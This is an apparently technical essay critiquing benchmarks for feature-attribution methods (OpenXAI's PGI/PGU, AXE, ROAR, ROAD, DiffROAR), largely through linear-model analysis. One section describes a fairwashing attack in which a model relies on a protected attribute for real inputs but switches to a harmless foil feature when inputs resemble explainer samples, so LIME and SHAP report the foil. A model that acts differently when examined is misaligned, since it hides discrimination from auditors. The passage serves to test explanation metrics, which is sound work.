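| Dataset | Random, PGI / PGU | Gradient, PGI / PGU | Gradient times input, PGI / PGU |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 0.039 / 0.098 | 0.076 / 0.073 | 0.046 / 0.096 |
| Adult | 0.043 / 0.130 | 0.124 / 0.065 | 0.062 / 0.124 |
| Synthetic | 0.047 / 0.122 | 0.096 / 0.090 | 0.086 / 0.100 |
| German Credit | 0.011 / 0.049 | 0.026 / 0.035 | 0.026 / 0.040 |
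| COMPAS | 0.029 / 0.072 | 0.058 / 0.055 | 0.033 / 0.070 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.009 / 0.026 | 0.024 / 0.012 | 0.013 / 0.023 |
| Framingham | 0.025 / 0.086 | 0.042 / 0.074 | 0.029 / 0.089 |
| Pima | 0.013 / 0.031 | 0.021 / 0.026 | 0.015 / 0.030 |

Gradient times input is now the method with near-random scores. On HELOC, its PGI is about a fifth of the way from the random score to the gradient's, and on Framingham, its PGU is worse than random. SHAP scores almost the same. Both methods compute contributions, which this test does not reward, so these scores are not evidence that the explanations are faulty. On the synthetic data, the gradient and gradient times input rank the features similarly, with a pairwise rank agreement of 0.877, and their scores are close.

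LIME scores slightly higher than the gradient on Adult, with a PGI of 0.126 against 0.124. Apart from sampling error, this would be impossible if the output were linear and every feature got the same Gaussian noise. But the code flips Adult's binary features instead of adding Gaussian noise to them. Flips are rare but large, and their mean square is about eight times that of the noise. When several features change at once, binary features can therefore matter more than their coefficients suggest, so ranking features by gradient magnitude need not give the highest PGI.

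### The leaderboard

In January 2026, OpenXAI's public leaderboard still showed the 2022 scores, not the corrected ones. It has no row for random numbers, so visitors can't see that the gradient scored about the same as random on HELOC and worse than random on Adult.

The leaderboard also has errors. For logistic regression on HELOC, the PGI and PGU columns are swapped relative to the 2022 paper. SmoothGrad, which scored best on both metrics in the paper, has the lowest PGI (0.054) and the highest PGU (0.177) on the leaderboard, which are the worst scores. LIME, which scored worst in the paper, has the best scores on the leaderboard. In the logistic regression results for German Credit, all eight faithfulness scores for gradient times input are identical to those for the synthetic dataset, which suggests that someone copied the row by mistake.

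## Objections to using the coefficients as the reference

Some researchers reject a linear model's coefficients as the reference explanation. They argue that one fixed list of coefficients cannot explain every prediction, that a feature unrelated to the outcome can have a large coefficient, and that altered inputs may not resemble anything in the real data.

### One list for every input

Rawal and colleagues propose that a metric should not always score the same explanation highest when the input changes, a principle they call local contextualization. A benchmark that compares every explanation with the coefficients violates this principle, because the coefficients are the same for every input. In their view, such a benchmark rewards a global description of the model, although it is meant to evaluate explanations of single predictions.

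Their reason is that a model can behave differently in different parts of the data. Neural networks do, but a linear model responds to a given change in the same way everywhere, so a correct account of its sensitivity must also be the same everywhere. Contributions, however, vary with the input. If feature 1 in the four-feature example rises from 0.1 to 2, its coefficient is still 3 but its contribution rises from 0.3 to 6. So if an explanation is supposed to give contributions, the objection holds, the coefficients are the wrong reference, and OpenXAI was wrong to mark SHAP down for disagreeing with them. The reference in *XAI-Units*, wᵢxᵢ, satisfies the principle.

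Rawal and colleagues also list PGI among the metrics that satisfy local contextualization, but it doesn't do so on a linear model. With noise of equal width, ranking features by gradient magnitude gives the best PGI at every input. PGI therefore always scores the same ranking highest, just as a comparison with the coefficients does.

A second principle, model relativism, applies the same idea to changes in the model. Rawal and colleagues point out that measures such as rank agreement give an explanation the same score whether the coefficients are (0.99, 0.01), (0.99, 0.98) or (0.02, 0.01). Yet the first feature is 99 times as influential as the second in the first model and barely more influential in the second model. This is a fair criticism of those measures, which use only the order and signs of the numbers, but not of the coefficients, which differ between the three models. A measure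 that uses the values can distinguish the models. Under independent noise of width 1, for example, the explanation (0.99, 0.01) has an infidelity of 0 for the first model and 0.94 for each of the others.

### A large coefficient on an uninformative feature

The objection from correlated inputs is older and comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, consider a recording with two channels. The first picks up a brain signal s together with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the disturbance:

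x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

A linear model can recover the signal perfectly by subtracting one channel from the other:

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = s

The two channels have coefficients of 1 and −1, which are equal in magnitude, although the second channel doesn't contain the signal. Anyone who read the coefficients as a map of where the signal occurs would wrongly conclude that it occurs in both channels. The paper's extreme example is a surgeon who uses such a map to decide where to cut.

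Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it is unrelated to the outcome on its own but improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an ordinary example, a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading.

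A suppressor can have the larger coefficient. In another example from the 2013 paper, the two classes have means of 1.5 and −1.5 in the first channel and the same mean in the second, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier has coefficients in the ratio 1 to 2. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for the first channel alone, 0.04 for the second alone, and 0.92 for the classifier's output. Part of the imbalance between the coefficients arises because the second channel varies much less. After both channels are standardised, the second coefficient is about 0.43 times the first, which is still far from zero.

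Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues propose replacing each coefficient with the covariance between that feature and the model's output, which they call an activation pattern. For f(x) = x₁ − x₂, the covariance is the variance of s for the first channel and zero for the second. The second channel's covariance is also zero in the example with the 1 to 2 ratio.

Switching from coefficients to contributions doesn't help. With a baseline of 0, x₂ contributes −d, which is zero only when there is no disturbance. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores that a range of methods give in a two-feature problem of this type. The gradient, LIME and SHAP give the suppressor a nonzero score. Integrated gradients does too, although the paper's formula for it is quadratic in the feature, whereas the method's definition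 gives the contribution.

Perturbation tests also assign importance to the suppressor. As a simple version of the image tests, Wilming and colleagues set a feature's coefficient to zero and measured the increase in the classifier's squared error. For the suppressor, the increase is α²c²s₁², where α is the first feature's coefficient, c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ is the width of the noise in the first. This is above zero whenever the noise is correlated. They conclude that such tests cannot serve as a gold standard for correct explanations.

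But the test is right about the model. Suppose that s = 1 and d = −3, so the inputs are −2 and −3 and the output is 1. Resetting x₂ to its mean of 0 changes the output to −2, which makes a correct prediction wrong. The second channel is uninformative about the signal on its own, but very informative once we know the first. Even the conditional version of the Shapley value, which takes the correlations in the data into account, gives the suppressor credit. If s and d are independent and standard normal, an input with s = 1 and d = −1 has x₁ = 0, and the expected signal given x₁ alone is 0. Once we also know that x₂ = −1, we can infer that the signal is 1, and each channel gets a Shapley value of ½.

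### Benchmarks that take the reference from the data

Several benchmarks build the suppressor objection into their scoring. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) counts a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Many popular methods performed poorly on linear data made to fit this definition when suppressors were present.

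*XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends the approach to nonlinear problems and keeps a linear scenario for comparison. Each image shows one of two tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from Tetris, against a noisy background or a photograph, and a classifier must identify the shape. In the linear scenario each shape has a fixed position, so a logistic regression on the pixels can tell them apart. The correct explanation is the set of pixels that the shapes determine, regardless of how the classifier uses the others. If the noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels, the pixels around a shape become suppressors, and a good classifier gives them nonzero weights.

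The benchmark compares 16 attribution methods with four controls that don't use the classifier, including random numbers and edge-detection filters. It uses three measures. Precision is the share of the top-ranked pixels that belong to the correct set. Importance mass accuracy is the share of total importance that falls on the correct set. The third, based on the earth mover's distance, measures how far the importance would have to move across the image to match the correct set. The images are 64 by 64 pixels. An additional 8-by-8 version has 25 datasets per scenario, each with 10,000 images, 80% of them for training.

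No method was best in every scenario, and many did not clearly beat the controls. The clearest failures were in the scenario where the shapes move and rotate and the scenario where the label follows an exclusive-or rule. The linear scenario is weaker evidence that explanations are close to random, but a low score is easiest to interpret there because the gradient is known to be exact.

The two-channel examples show how low an exact gradient can score against this kind of reference. The correct set contains only x₁. With coefficients 1 and −1, x₁ receives half of the gradient's importance, the same as the average for random numbers. With coefficients in the ratio 1 to 2, x₁ receives only a third, and precision is 0, compared with 0.5 for random numbers. A linear model's gradient can therefore match random numbers or score below them, even without perturbation or coding errors, because the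 benchmark's reference describes the data rather than the model.

### Explaining the model and explaining the data

Chen and colleagues describe the choice as being true to the model or true to the data. In their loan example, resetting features in order of their contributions lowered the predicted risk fastest. This example favors being true to the model, because the applicant wants to know how this bank's formula works.

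To argue for explaining the data, they use a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated the response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise, and fitted a sparse linear regression. This kind of regression tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and give the others coefficients of zero, so it may leave out genes that matter. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values, which share credit among correlated features, recovered more of the 40 than ranking by contributions. Both rankings beat a random order. A biologist would prefer the conditional Shapley ranking, since the regression is only a tool for finding the genes.

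Sharing credit in this way also misleads anyone who wants to understand the model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. They left out body mass index, but the conditional Shapley values still gave it some importance because it correlates with features that the model does use. Chen and colleagues say this can help detect bias, since a model may depend on an excluded attribute through features correlated with it, but they note that an ordinary correlation analysis can do that too.

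Much of the disagreement about suppressors is about what it means to change a feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* argues that in an example equivalent to x₁ − x₂, intervening on x₂ would not affect the model's output. This is true if the intervention happens in the world, since a stronger heartbeat raises both channels by the same amount and leaves their difference unchanged. But the output does change if someone alters only the recorded value of x₂, which is what a perturbation test does and what a coefficient describes. In the medical example, a patient who grows older changes in both age and blood pressure, so the prediction may not change. If a clerk enters the wrong age, the blood pressure reading stays the same and the prediction changes by the age coefficient times the error.

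An auditor may need to know both whether a model uses group membership and whether its output is related to group membership. Suppose a hiring test underrates one group by 5 points, and a model adds 5 points back for members of that group. The coefficient on group membership is 5, and two applicants with the same test score but different recorded groups get different results. But if ability is unrelated to group membership, so is the model's output, because the adjustment only cancels the bias in the test. The coefficient correctly shows that the model uses group membership, but not whether this use discriminates or corrects for discrimination. To determine that, the auditor needs to know how the data arose.

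*Explainable AI needs formalization* accepts that different people need different explanations. It gives the example of a developer who wants to remove unused inputs and so needs to know every feature the model uses. For a linear model, these are the features with nonzero coefficients, including suppressors. The paper objects that methods for finding these features are routinely presented as ways to answer other questions, such as which features cause a disease. The same objection applies in reverse to researchers who use a data-based reference in a benchmark and then report that the gradient is unfaithful to the model.

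### Inputs unlike any real data

Resetting one feature or adding noise to it can produce combinations that never occur, such as a tall adult with the weight of a child. The third principle of Rawal and colleagues, on-manifold evaluation, is that an explanation's score should not depend on how the model behaves for such inputs. The manifold is the region where real data lie.

Researchers who work on Shapley values disagree over the same concern. Sarpong and Commey report that one group recommends changing features independently, because the alternative confuses association with causation. Another group, writing about risk management, objects that changing features independently evaluates the model where there are no data and can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features.

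Suppose, for example, that x₁ and x₂ are almost always equal and the fitted model is f(x) = 10x₁ − 9x₂. For an input with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, the output is 1 but the contributions are 10 and −9. The conditional Shapley values are ½ each, which seem far more sensible. On real inputs the model is practically the same as f(x) = x₁, and the large coefficients noticeably affect the output only when the two features differ.

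The coefficients are still exact in this case, since raising x₁ alone by 1 does raise the output by 10. Whether that matters depends on whether one feature can change without the other, for example because of a data-entry error, a new population or an applicant who manipulates one of them. A linear model applies the same coefficients to realistic and unrealistic inputs, so its behavior cannot differ in kind between them.

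Rawal and colleagues also argue that metrics such as PGI are biased towards certain explainers. They consider metrics that use an explanation to predict the model's output at points sampled around the input and then add up the errors. The explanation with the smallest total error scores best, so the choice of points determines which explanation that is. With squared errors and Gaussian noise, it is a form of LIME, which becomes the gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. For points that switch features between their actual and average values, Rawal and colleagues identify the best-scoring explanation with SHAP.

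This argument applies better to infidelity than to PGI, which uses the explanation only to choose which features get noise, not to predict anything. Even for infidelity, the argument is weak when the model is linear. The gradient then has zero infidelity whichever points the tester chooses, so a biased choice of points can't explain why it scores best. PGI does favor the gradient over contributions on linear models, but this is because the noise has the same width for every feature.

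### The random explainer on OpenXAI

To test the metrics, Rawal and colleagues ran seven explainers, one of them random, on a linear model and a neural network for each of four OpenXAI datasets: German Credit, COMPAS, Adult and HELOC. They argue that a good metric should clearly separate the random explainer from the others, and they found that no earlier metric did so reliably. The random explainer ranked particularly well on PGI and PGU. They attribute this to the width of the noise and take it as further evidence against testing explanations by perturbation.

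For the linear models, this conclusion goes too far. Changing the width of small noise multiplies every explanation's score by the same factor, so it can't raise the random explainer's rank. The finding also conflicts with the scores Agarwal and colleagues published in 2024, in which random numbers do worse than both the gradient and gradient times input on both metrics for all four datasets. Sorting features by signed value, as OpenXAI's 2022 code probably did, would raise the random explainer's rank as Rawal and colleagues describe. Scoring hard labels instead of probabilities would also raise it, because many explanations would then tie at zero.

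### AXE: predicting the output from the top features

Rawal and colleagues propose a metric that needs neither a reference explanation nor altered inputs. They call it AXE, short for ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation. It rests on the idea that knowing the important features should help a person predict what the model will do. For each input, the tester

1. takes the n features with the largest attributions in absolute value,
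2. finds the k other inputs in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone,
3. predicts the model's label for the input from the labels that the model gave to these neighbours, and
4. checks whether the prediction is right.

The score is the share of correct predictions over the dataset. As published, the algorithm does not remove the input from the data before searching for its nearest neighbours. With k = 1, the nearest neighbour would then be the input itself and every explanation would score 1, so the implementation presumably leaves it out.

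The paper illustrates AXE on the same two-feature model for which PGI gave zero scores. This model outputs 1 if the first feature is positive. The data form four clusters, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). For the point (2, 2), nearly all the neighbours on the first feature have the label 1, so an explanation that names this feature scores close to 1. The neighbours on the second feature have mixed labels, so naming it scores about 0.5.

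The score can be coarse for a single input. Rawal and colleagues apply AXE with n = 4 and k = 5 to the four explanations of one diabetes prediction described earlier, and report 1.0 for SHAP, 0.8 for integrated gradients, 0.6 for LIME and 0.4 for the gradient. These scores are apparently fractions of five neighbours, so each step in the ranking depends on one patient's label.

On a linear model, AXE tends to give higher scores to explanations that rank features by their contributions. In the four-feature example with independent standard normal features, our input has an output of 6.8, which puts it in the positive class if the threshold is zero. Among inputs with the same value of feature 2, 89% are positive. The share is 80% for feature 3, 55% for feature 1 and 45% for feature 4. Ranking the features by signed contribution gives the same order. Feature 1 has the largest coefficient, but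 its value predicts the class only slightly better than chance.

Averages over many inputs follow the same pattern. Suppose a model has two such features and no constant, and AXE uses one top feature and many neighbours. The feature with the larger contribution always has the same sign as the output, so naming it scores 1. With coefficients of 3 and 1, naming the feature with the larger coefficient, as the gradient does, scores 0.90, and naming one at random scores 0.75. If the coefficients are equal, the gradient also scores 0.75. AXE can therefore score an exact gradient the same as random numbers, a result that Rawal and colleagues count against other metrics.

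### Features that copy one another

AXE has a more serious limitation when features are correlated. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and the model uses only x₁. Every input has the same neighbours on x₂ as on x₁, with the same labels, so AXE gives the same score to an explanation with x₂ as the important feature as to one with x₁. PGI distinguishes the two explanations because adding noise to x₂ alone doesn't change the output.

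An unused feature can even score higher than the used ones. For example, a credit model might add up card debt and student debt and ignore a column that holds their total. An explanation that names only the total scores 1, because the total determines the output, but one that names only card debt or only student debt scores less.

The table gives AXE scores for explanations that name one feature, using many neighbours and plenty of data. In the first row, the signal is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the noise is standard normal. In the other rows, x₁ and x₃ are independent and standard normal.

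| Model | What x₂ is | Coefficients of x₁, x₂ | Covariance of x₁, x₂ with output | AXE for naming x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | The noise in x₁ | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0.84, 0.50 |
| x₁ | A copy of x₁ | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| x₁ + x₃ | The sum of x₁ and x₃ | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 0.75, 1.00 |

In all three rows, AXE agrees with the covariance and not with the coefficients. It gives no credit to a suppressor the model uses and full credit to a copy the model ignores. Rawal and colleagues say AXE satisfies model relativism because it uses the model's predictions instead of the true labels. But AXE measures how well a feature predicts those predictions within the data, and a feature can do this without affecting them.

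### Fairwashing and models that agree on the data

The best evidence for AXE comes from models designed to mislead explainers. Rawal and colleagues reproduced an attack on LIME and SHAP in which a model bases its decisions on a protected attribute, such as race or gender, whenever the input looks real. When an input looks like one of the artificial points that LIME or SHAP generates, the model switches to a harmless "foil" feature. The explainer then reports the foil as the most important feature, although it plays no part in decisions about real people.

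They tested ten such cases from credit and criminal justice data and checked whether each metric scored explanations naming the protected attribute above those naming a foil. PGI failed in three cases, PGU in seven and AXE in none. In one of the COMPAS models, for example, PGI was 0.006 for the explanation naming the protected attribute and 0.035 for the one naming the foil, while AXE was 0.968 and 0.761 respectively.

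This count overstates how well PGI did. In two of the cases it passed, explanations that named an irrelevant feature scored highest. In one of those, the irrelevant feature scored 0.067 and the protected attribute 0.006. The protected attribute had the highest PGI outright in only four of the ten cases.

These results show that noise tests can fail badly on a model that behaves differently for unrealistic inputs. They don't apply to linear models, which cannot be built to do this. PGI correctly measured the model's response at the points it sampled, because the model did depend on the foil there. The mistake was using those points to judge decisions about real applicants.

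A follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney et al., 2026), presents the same experiment in terms of Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that make similar predictions, possibly by different means. Explanations should help people choose between such models, for example by revealing which ones use a protected attribute, and the paper states that AXE can determine when a model does so.

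The ten cases are easy tests of that claim. The protected attribute almost completely determined each model's decisions on real data, so naming it scored between 0.955 and 1.000. None of the foils came close to duplicating it, and they scored between 0.680 and 0.765. If the data had contained a near copy of the protected attribute, such as a neighbourhood code in a segregated city, naming the copy would have scored about as well.

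The copied feature also brings two of the principles into conflict. Suppose one model uses x₁ and another uses its copy x₂. Model relativism requires different explanations because the models work differently, but on-manifold evaluation rules out the only inputs that could reveal the difference, those where x₁ and x₂ disagree. The follow-up tries to reconcile the principles by requiring different explanations when the internal mechanisms differ and the same explanation when they don't. AXE can't make that distinction, because its only information about a model is a list of predictions on real data, and the two models' lists are identical. Their coefficients differ, with (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second.

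## Neural networks: does the linear analysis explain near-random gradients?

Many of the published near-random scores for gradients come from image classifiers. The linear analysis applies only partly to these classifiers, because a network's gradient is exact only for small enough changes to the input, and a test that replaces pixels makes large changes.

### Where a network is linear

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, z): they pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For a given input, each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network is a linear function:

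f(x + d) − f(x) = w(x)·d

Here w(x) is the gradient at x. Inputs with the same pattern of on and off units form a region, and the gradient is exact for any change that stays inside it. The network has different coefficients beyond the region's boundary.

Take f(x) = x₁ + 3·max(0, x₂ − 1) at the input (2, 1.1), with a baseline of 0. The output is 2.3 and the gradient is (1, 3). Raising x₂ by 0.5 raises the output by 1.5, as the gradient predicts. But resetting x₂ to 0 lowers the output by only 0.3, not the predicted 3 × 1.1 = 3.3, because the unit switches off at x₂ = 1. Resetting x₁ lowers the output by 2, so a good deletion order starts with x₁. The gradient puts x₂ first, and so does gradient times input, which would give the best order on a linear model. Integrated gradients gives the correct attributions, 2 and 0.3, because the unit is on for only the last 9% of the path from the baseline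 to the input.

The tie under a mean baseline does not hold for networks either. Its proof requires the same feature order for every input, but a network's gradient changes from one input to the next. The result for noise still holds if the noise is narrow enough. In the example, noise of width 0.01 almost never switches the unit, so ranking by gradient magnitude is still best.

### Removing pixels and retraining

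Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, raised a different worry about replacing pixels. A classifier may fail on the altered images because they look unlike its training data, not because the missing pixels mattered. Their remedy was ROAR, short for remove and retrain. The tester

1. computes an explanation for every training and test image,
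2. replaces the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average color,
3. trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and
4. measures its accuracy on the altered test images.

An explanation scores better when accuracy is lower. The researchers tested 18 attribution methods with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on three photo collections: ImageNet (1,000 categories of objects), Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They trained five networks for every combination.

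Retrained networks needed very few pixels. On ImageNet, accuracy was 76.7% with full images and still 63.5% when networks were retrained on images with 90% of the pixels removed at random. Without retraining, the same removal cut accuracy to 0.5%. Removing the 90% of pixels that the gradient ranked highest left accuracy at 66.8%. This is higher than after random removal, so the gradient did worse than random on this test. Integrated gradients left accuracy at 68.2%, and guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, left it at 70.4%. All three methods also did worse than random on the other two collections.

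This result became a standard reason to distrust gradients. It shows less than it seems to, for reasons that already appear in linear models.

### Retraining a linear model

Suppose the target is y = 2s + t, where s and t are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Features 1 and 2 both equal s, and feature 3 equals t. The model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₃ predicts y perfectly and ignores x₂. Its gradient is (2, 0, 1). The table gives the share of the target's variance that the model explains after the tester resets one or two features to their means.

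| Order of removal | Original model, after 1 and 2 | Retrained model, after 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: 1, 3, 2 | 20%, 0% | 100%, 80% |
| Reverse of gradient: 2, 3, 1 | 100%, 80% | 100%, 80% |
| Random, average | 67%, 33% | 93%, 60% |

Removing x₁ ruins the predictions if the model is not retrained, and the gradient's order is then the best possible. After retraining, removing x₁ does not hurt the predictions, because the new model uses x₂ instead. The gradient's order then scores the same as its reverse, and both do worse than a random order. A random order sometimes removes both copies early, but the gradient's order never does, because the model gives x₂ no weight.

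Hooker and colleagues recognised the redundancy problem. They argued that testing several removal levels would reveal it as a sudden drop once the last copy is gone, and they advised testers to blank, before retraining, any inputs the model is known not to use. Blanking x₂ first fixes this example. But the model 1.99x₁ + 0.01x₂ + x₃ makes the same predictions, has the same gradient order and uses every input, so the advice would not apply to it.

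Their own check of ROAR used a linear model with 16 features, four of which carried information about the label. The other 12 contained only noise, most of it shared with the informative four. When the researchers removed the 12 first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost nothing until all 12 were gone. The original model did depend on the noise features, because a least-squares model uses them as suppressors to cancel the shared noise, although the researchers took its drop in accuracy as a false alarm. Unlike a deletion test, which measures what one particular model does, ROAR measures how much information about the label is left in the data.

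### Pixels with negative gradients

The main ROAR experiments ranked pixels by the signed values of the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Removing the top 90% therefore leaves the pixels with the most negative attributions, many of which are large in magnitude. Ranking a linear model's features by signed coefficient likewise leaves those with large negative coefficients until last.

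An appendix to the ROAR paper has the data to check this. The researchers also ran the opposite test, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. The table compares the accuracy of networks retrained on the highest-ranked tenth of the pixels and networks retrained on the lowest-ranked tenth, which ROAR leaves after removing 90%.

| Ranking | ImageNet, highest / lowest tenth | Birdsnap, highest / lowest tenth | Food 101, highest / lowest tenth |
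|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.6 / 63.5 | 37.2 / 38.1 | 68.1 / 68.4 |
| Gradient | 67.6 / 66.8 | 57.5 / 56.1 | 78.8 / 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 70.4 / 68.2 | 62.6 / 60.3 | 82.4 / 80.9 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.3 / 11.1 | 55.3 / 12.4 | 73.1 / 8.3 |

The gradient's ranking is not random. On Birdsnap, accuracy is 20 points higher with the gradient's highest tenth than with a random tenth. But its lowest tenth is almost as useful as its highest, which lowers its ROAR score. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients of noisy copies of the image, so it has no negative values and its lowest tenth is uninformative.

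Hooker and colleagues set the keeping test aside because its accuracies fell in a narrow range, which made it poor at telling methods apart. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argued that the removal test seemed better at this only because it mixed signed rankings with squared ones.

They call the underlying problem the Sign issue and explain how it can create new information. Suppose a shape appears in 80% of the images of class B and 40% of the images of class A, and the two classes are equally common. Finding the shape in an image lowers the probability of A from one half to one third. The shape is evidence for B, so it gets a positive attribution in B's images and a negative one in A's. Removing the highest-ranked pixels deletes the shape from B's images but leaves it in A's. Any image that still has the shape then belongs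 to A, and the retrained network can learn this.

A shared feature of this kind does not always become more informative, although Cai and colleagues state as a theorem that it does. Suppose classes A, B and C are equally common, and the shape appears in every image of B, 1% of A's images and none of C's. Removing it from B's images reduces the information it carries about A from 0.23 bits to 0.005. The mechanism works only if the feature is reasonably common in both classes.

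### Keeping pixels instead of removing them

As a remedy, Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked pixels and rewarding high accuracy. They also replace full retraining with briefly training only the network's last layer on a tenth of the training images. This is about 100 times faster, and because the other layers stay frozen, the model being tested stays closer to the original. In the linear example, a frozen model could not have switched to the spare copy so easily.

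They tested a small network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and larger ones on CIFAR-10 and STL10 (photographs in ten classes). An extended version, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), gives the accuracies with a tenth of the pixels left. Each cell lists the results for random, gradient and integrated gradients, in that order.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL10 |
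|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth kept, full retraining (ROAR, lower is better) | 78.6 / 88.9 / 97.0 | 63.3 / 74.1 / 79.5 | 60.2 / 62.2 / 60.7 |
| Highest tenth kept, full retraining (higher is better) | 78.6 / 94.4 / 99.0 | 63.3 / 72.6 / 83.9 | 60.2 / 60.4 / 72.0 |
| Highest tenth kept, last layer only (higher is better) | 32.9 / 59.2 / 96.5 | 19.1 / 19.8 / 31.6 | 15.3 / 19.2 / 36.3 |

All the explanations do worse than random under ROAR and better than random in the other two tests. The remedy clearly separates integrated gradients from random but does much less for the plain gradient, which is only 0.7 points above random on CIFAR-10 in the last test.

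The evidence that the new tests are more accurate is partly circular. Cai and colleagues expect integrated gradients to be the best of their methods on theoretical grounds, and they treat a test's agreement with that expectation as evidence for the test. They also fill in removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses. On a linear model, this choice alone would favor integrated gradients over the plain gradient, even though both are exact.

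### The shape of the removed region

A retrained network can also learn from the location of the missing pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so the tester blanks out the left side of some images and the right side of others. The retrained network can then tell where the object was from which side is blank, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

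To measure this leak, they trained a network on the masks alone, which are black-and-white maps showing only which pixels were removed. On CIFAR-10, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from the most revealing explanation method, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images.

An exact gradient can leak the model's prediction in the same way. A linear classifier with several classes has one list of coefficients per class, and the gradient of the predicted class's score is that class's list. All images classified as cats therefore lose the same pixels, which differ from those lost by images classified as dogs. A retrained network that can recognise the filled-in pixels can recover the original model's prediction from the mask, however many pixels are removed. With two classes and a single score, ranking pixels by signed gradient also leaks the prediction, but ranking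 them by magnitude does not, because w and −w have the same magnitudes.

Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD (remove and debias), reduces the leak by making the removed pixels hard to spot. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise, and solves for all the missing pixels at once. They ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a constant fill-in and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. With the new fill-in, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also became largely unnecessary. When the most important pixels went first, rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, up from 0.15. Skipping it cut the computing time by about 99%. Researchers still use ROAD to check for leakage. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine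 Feature Attribution* (2026), for instance, reports it alongside insertion and deletion.

Some effects of the mask's shape remain even when the mask is hidden. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two kinds of random removal on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. Neither kind depends on the model. After retraining, accuracy was 62.0% when 90% of the pixels were missing at random, but only 5.3% when the missing 90% formed a single randomly placed rectangle. The rectangle can hide the whole bird, whereas removing scattered pixels leaves enough of the picture to reconstruct the rest.

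The random control in ROAR removes scattered pixels, so a method that marks compact areas can beat it without using any information about the network. Song and colleagues confirmed this by blurring the attribution maps, which cannot add information about the network but improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Some of SmoothGrad-Squared's large lead may have the same cause, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tends to remove whole objects.

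### Standard and adversarially trained networks

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces DiffROAR, a version of ROAR that avoids the Sign issue. DiffROAR ranks pixels by gradient magnitude. The score is the accuracy of a network retrained on only the top-ranked pixels minus the accuracy of one retrained on only the bottom-ranked pixels. A random ranking scores zero on average.

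They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered slightly to mislead them. For ordinary networks, the results varied with the data:

- On SVHN (photographed house numbers), the gradient scored above zero at every level.
- On Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), it did no better than random.
- On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it scored below zero when the networks kept less than about 40% of the pixels, so the bottom-ranked pixels were the more useful ones.

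Gradients of adversarially trained networks scored above zero in almost every case. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the pixels kept, the gradients of three other network designs scored about −5, 1 and 2 percentage points after ordinary training, and all scored about 15 after adversarial training.

To find out why, Shah and colleagues built images from two blocks stacked in random order. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other held a fixed pattern that carried no information. Ordinary networks classified 99.99% of the images correctly, but their gradients highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always in the top block, the gradients highlighted only the digit. The researchers concluded that the gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. Adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit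 in both cases.

A simplified version has ten features. One of the first five, chosen at random for each input, equals the label, 1 or −1, and the rest are 0. Shah and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer can separate the classes with the largest possible margin and still have a gradient of equal size at all five positions. They count this as a failure of the gradient. But the linear model f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ also classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 at each of these positions because a change at any of them would change the output. Contributions relative to a baseline of 0 are nonzero only at the position that holds the label. A deletion test removes that feature first when features are ordered by contribution, at step 3 on average when they are ordered by gradient, and at step 5.5 on average when the order is random.

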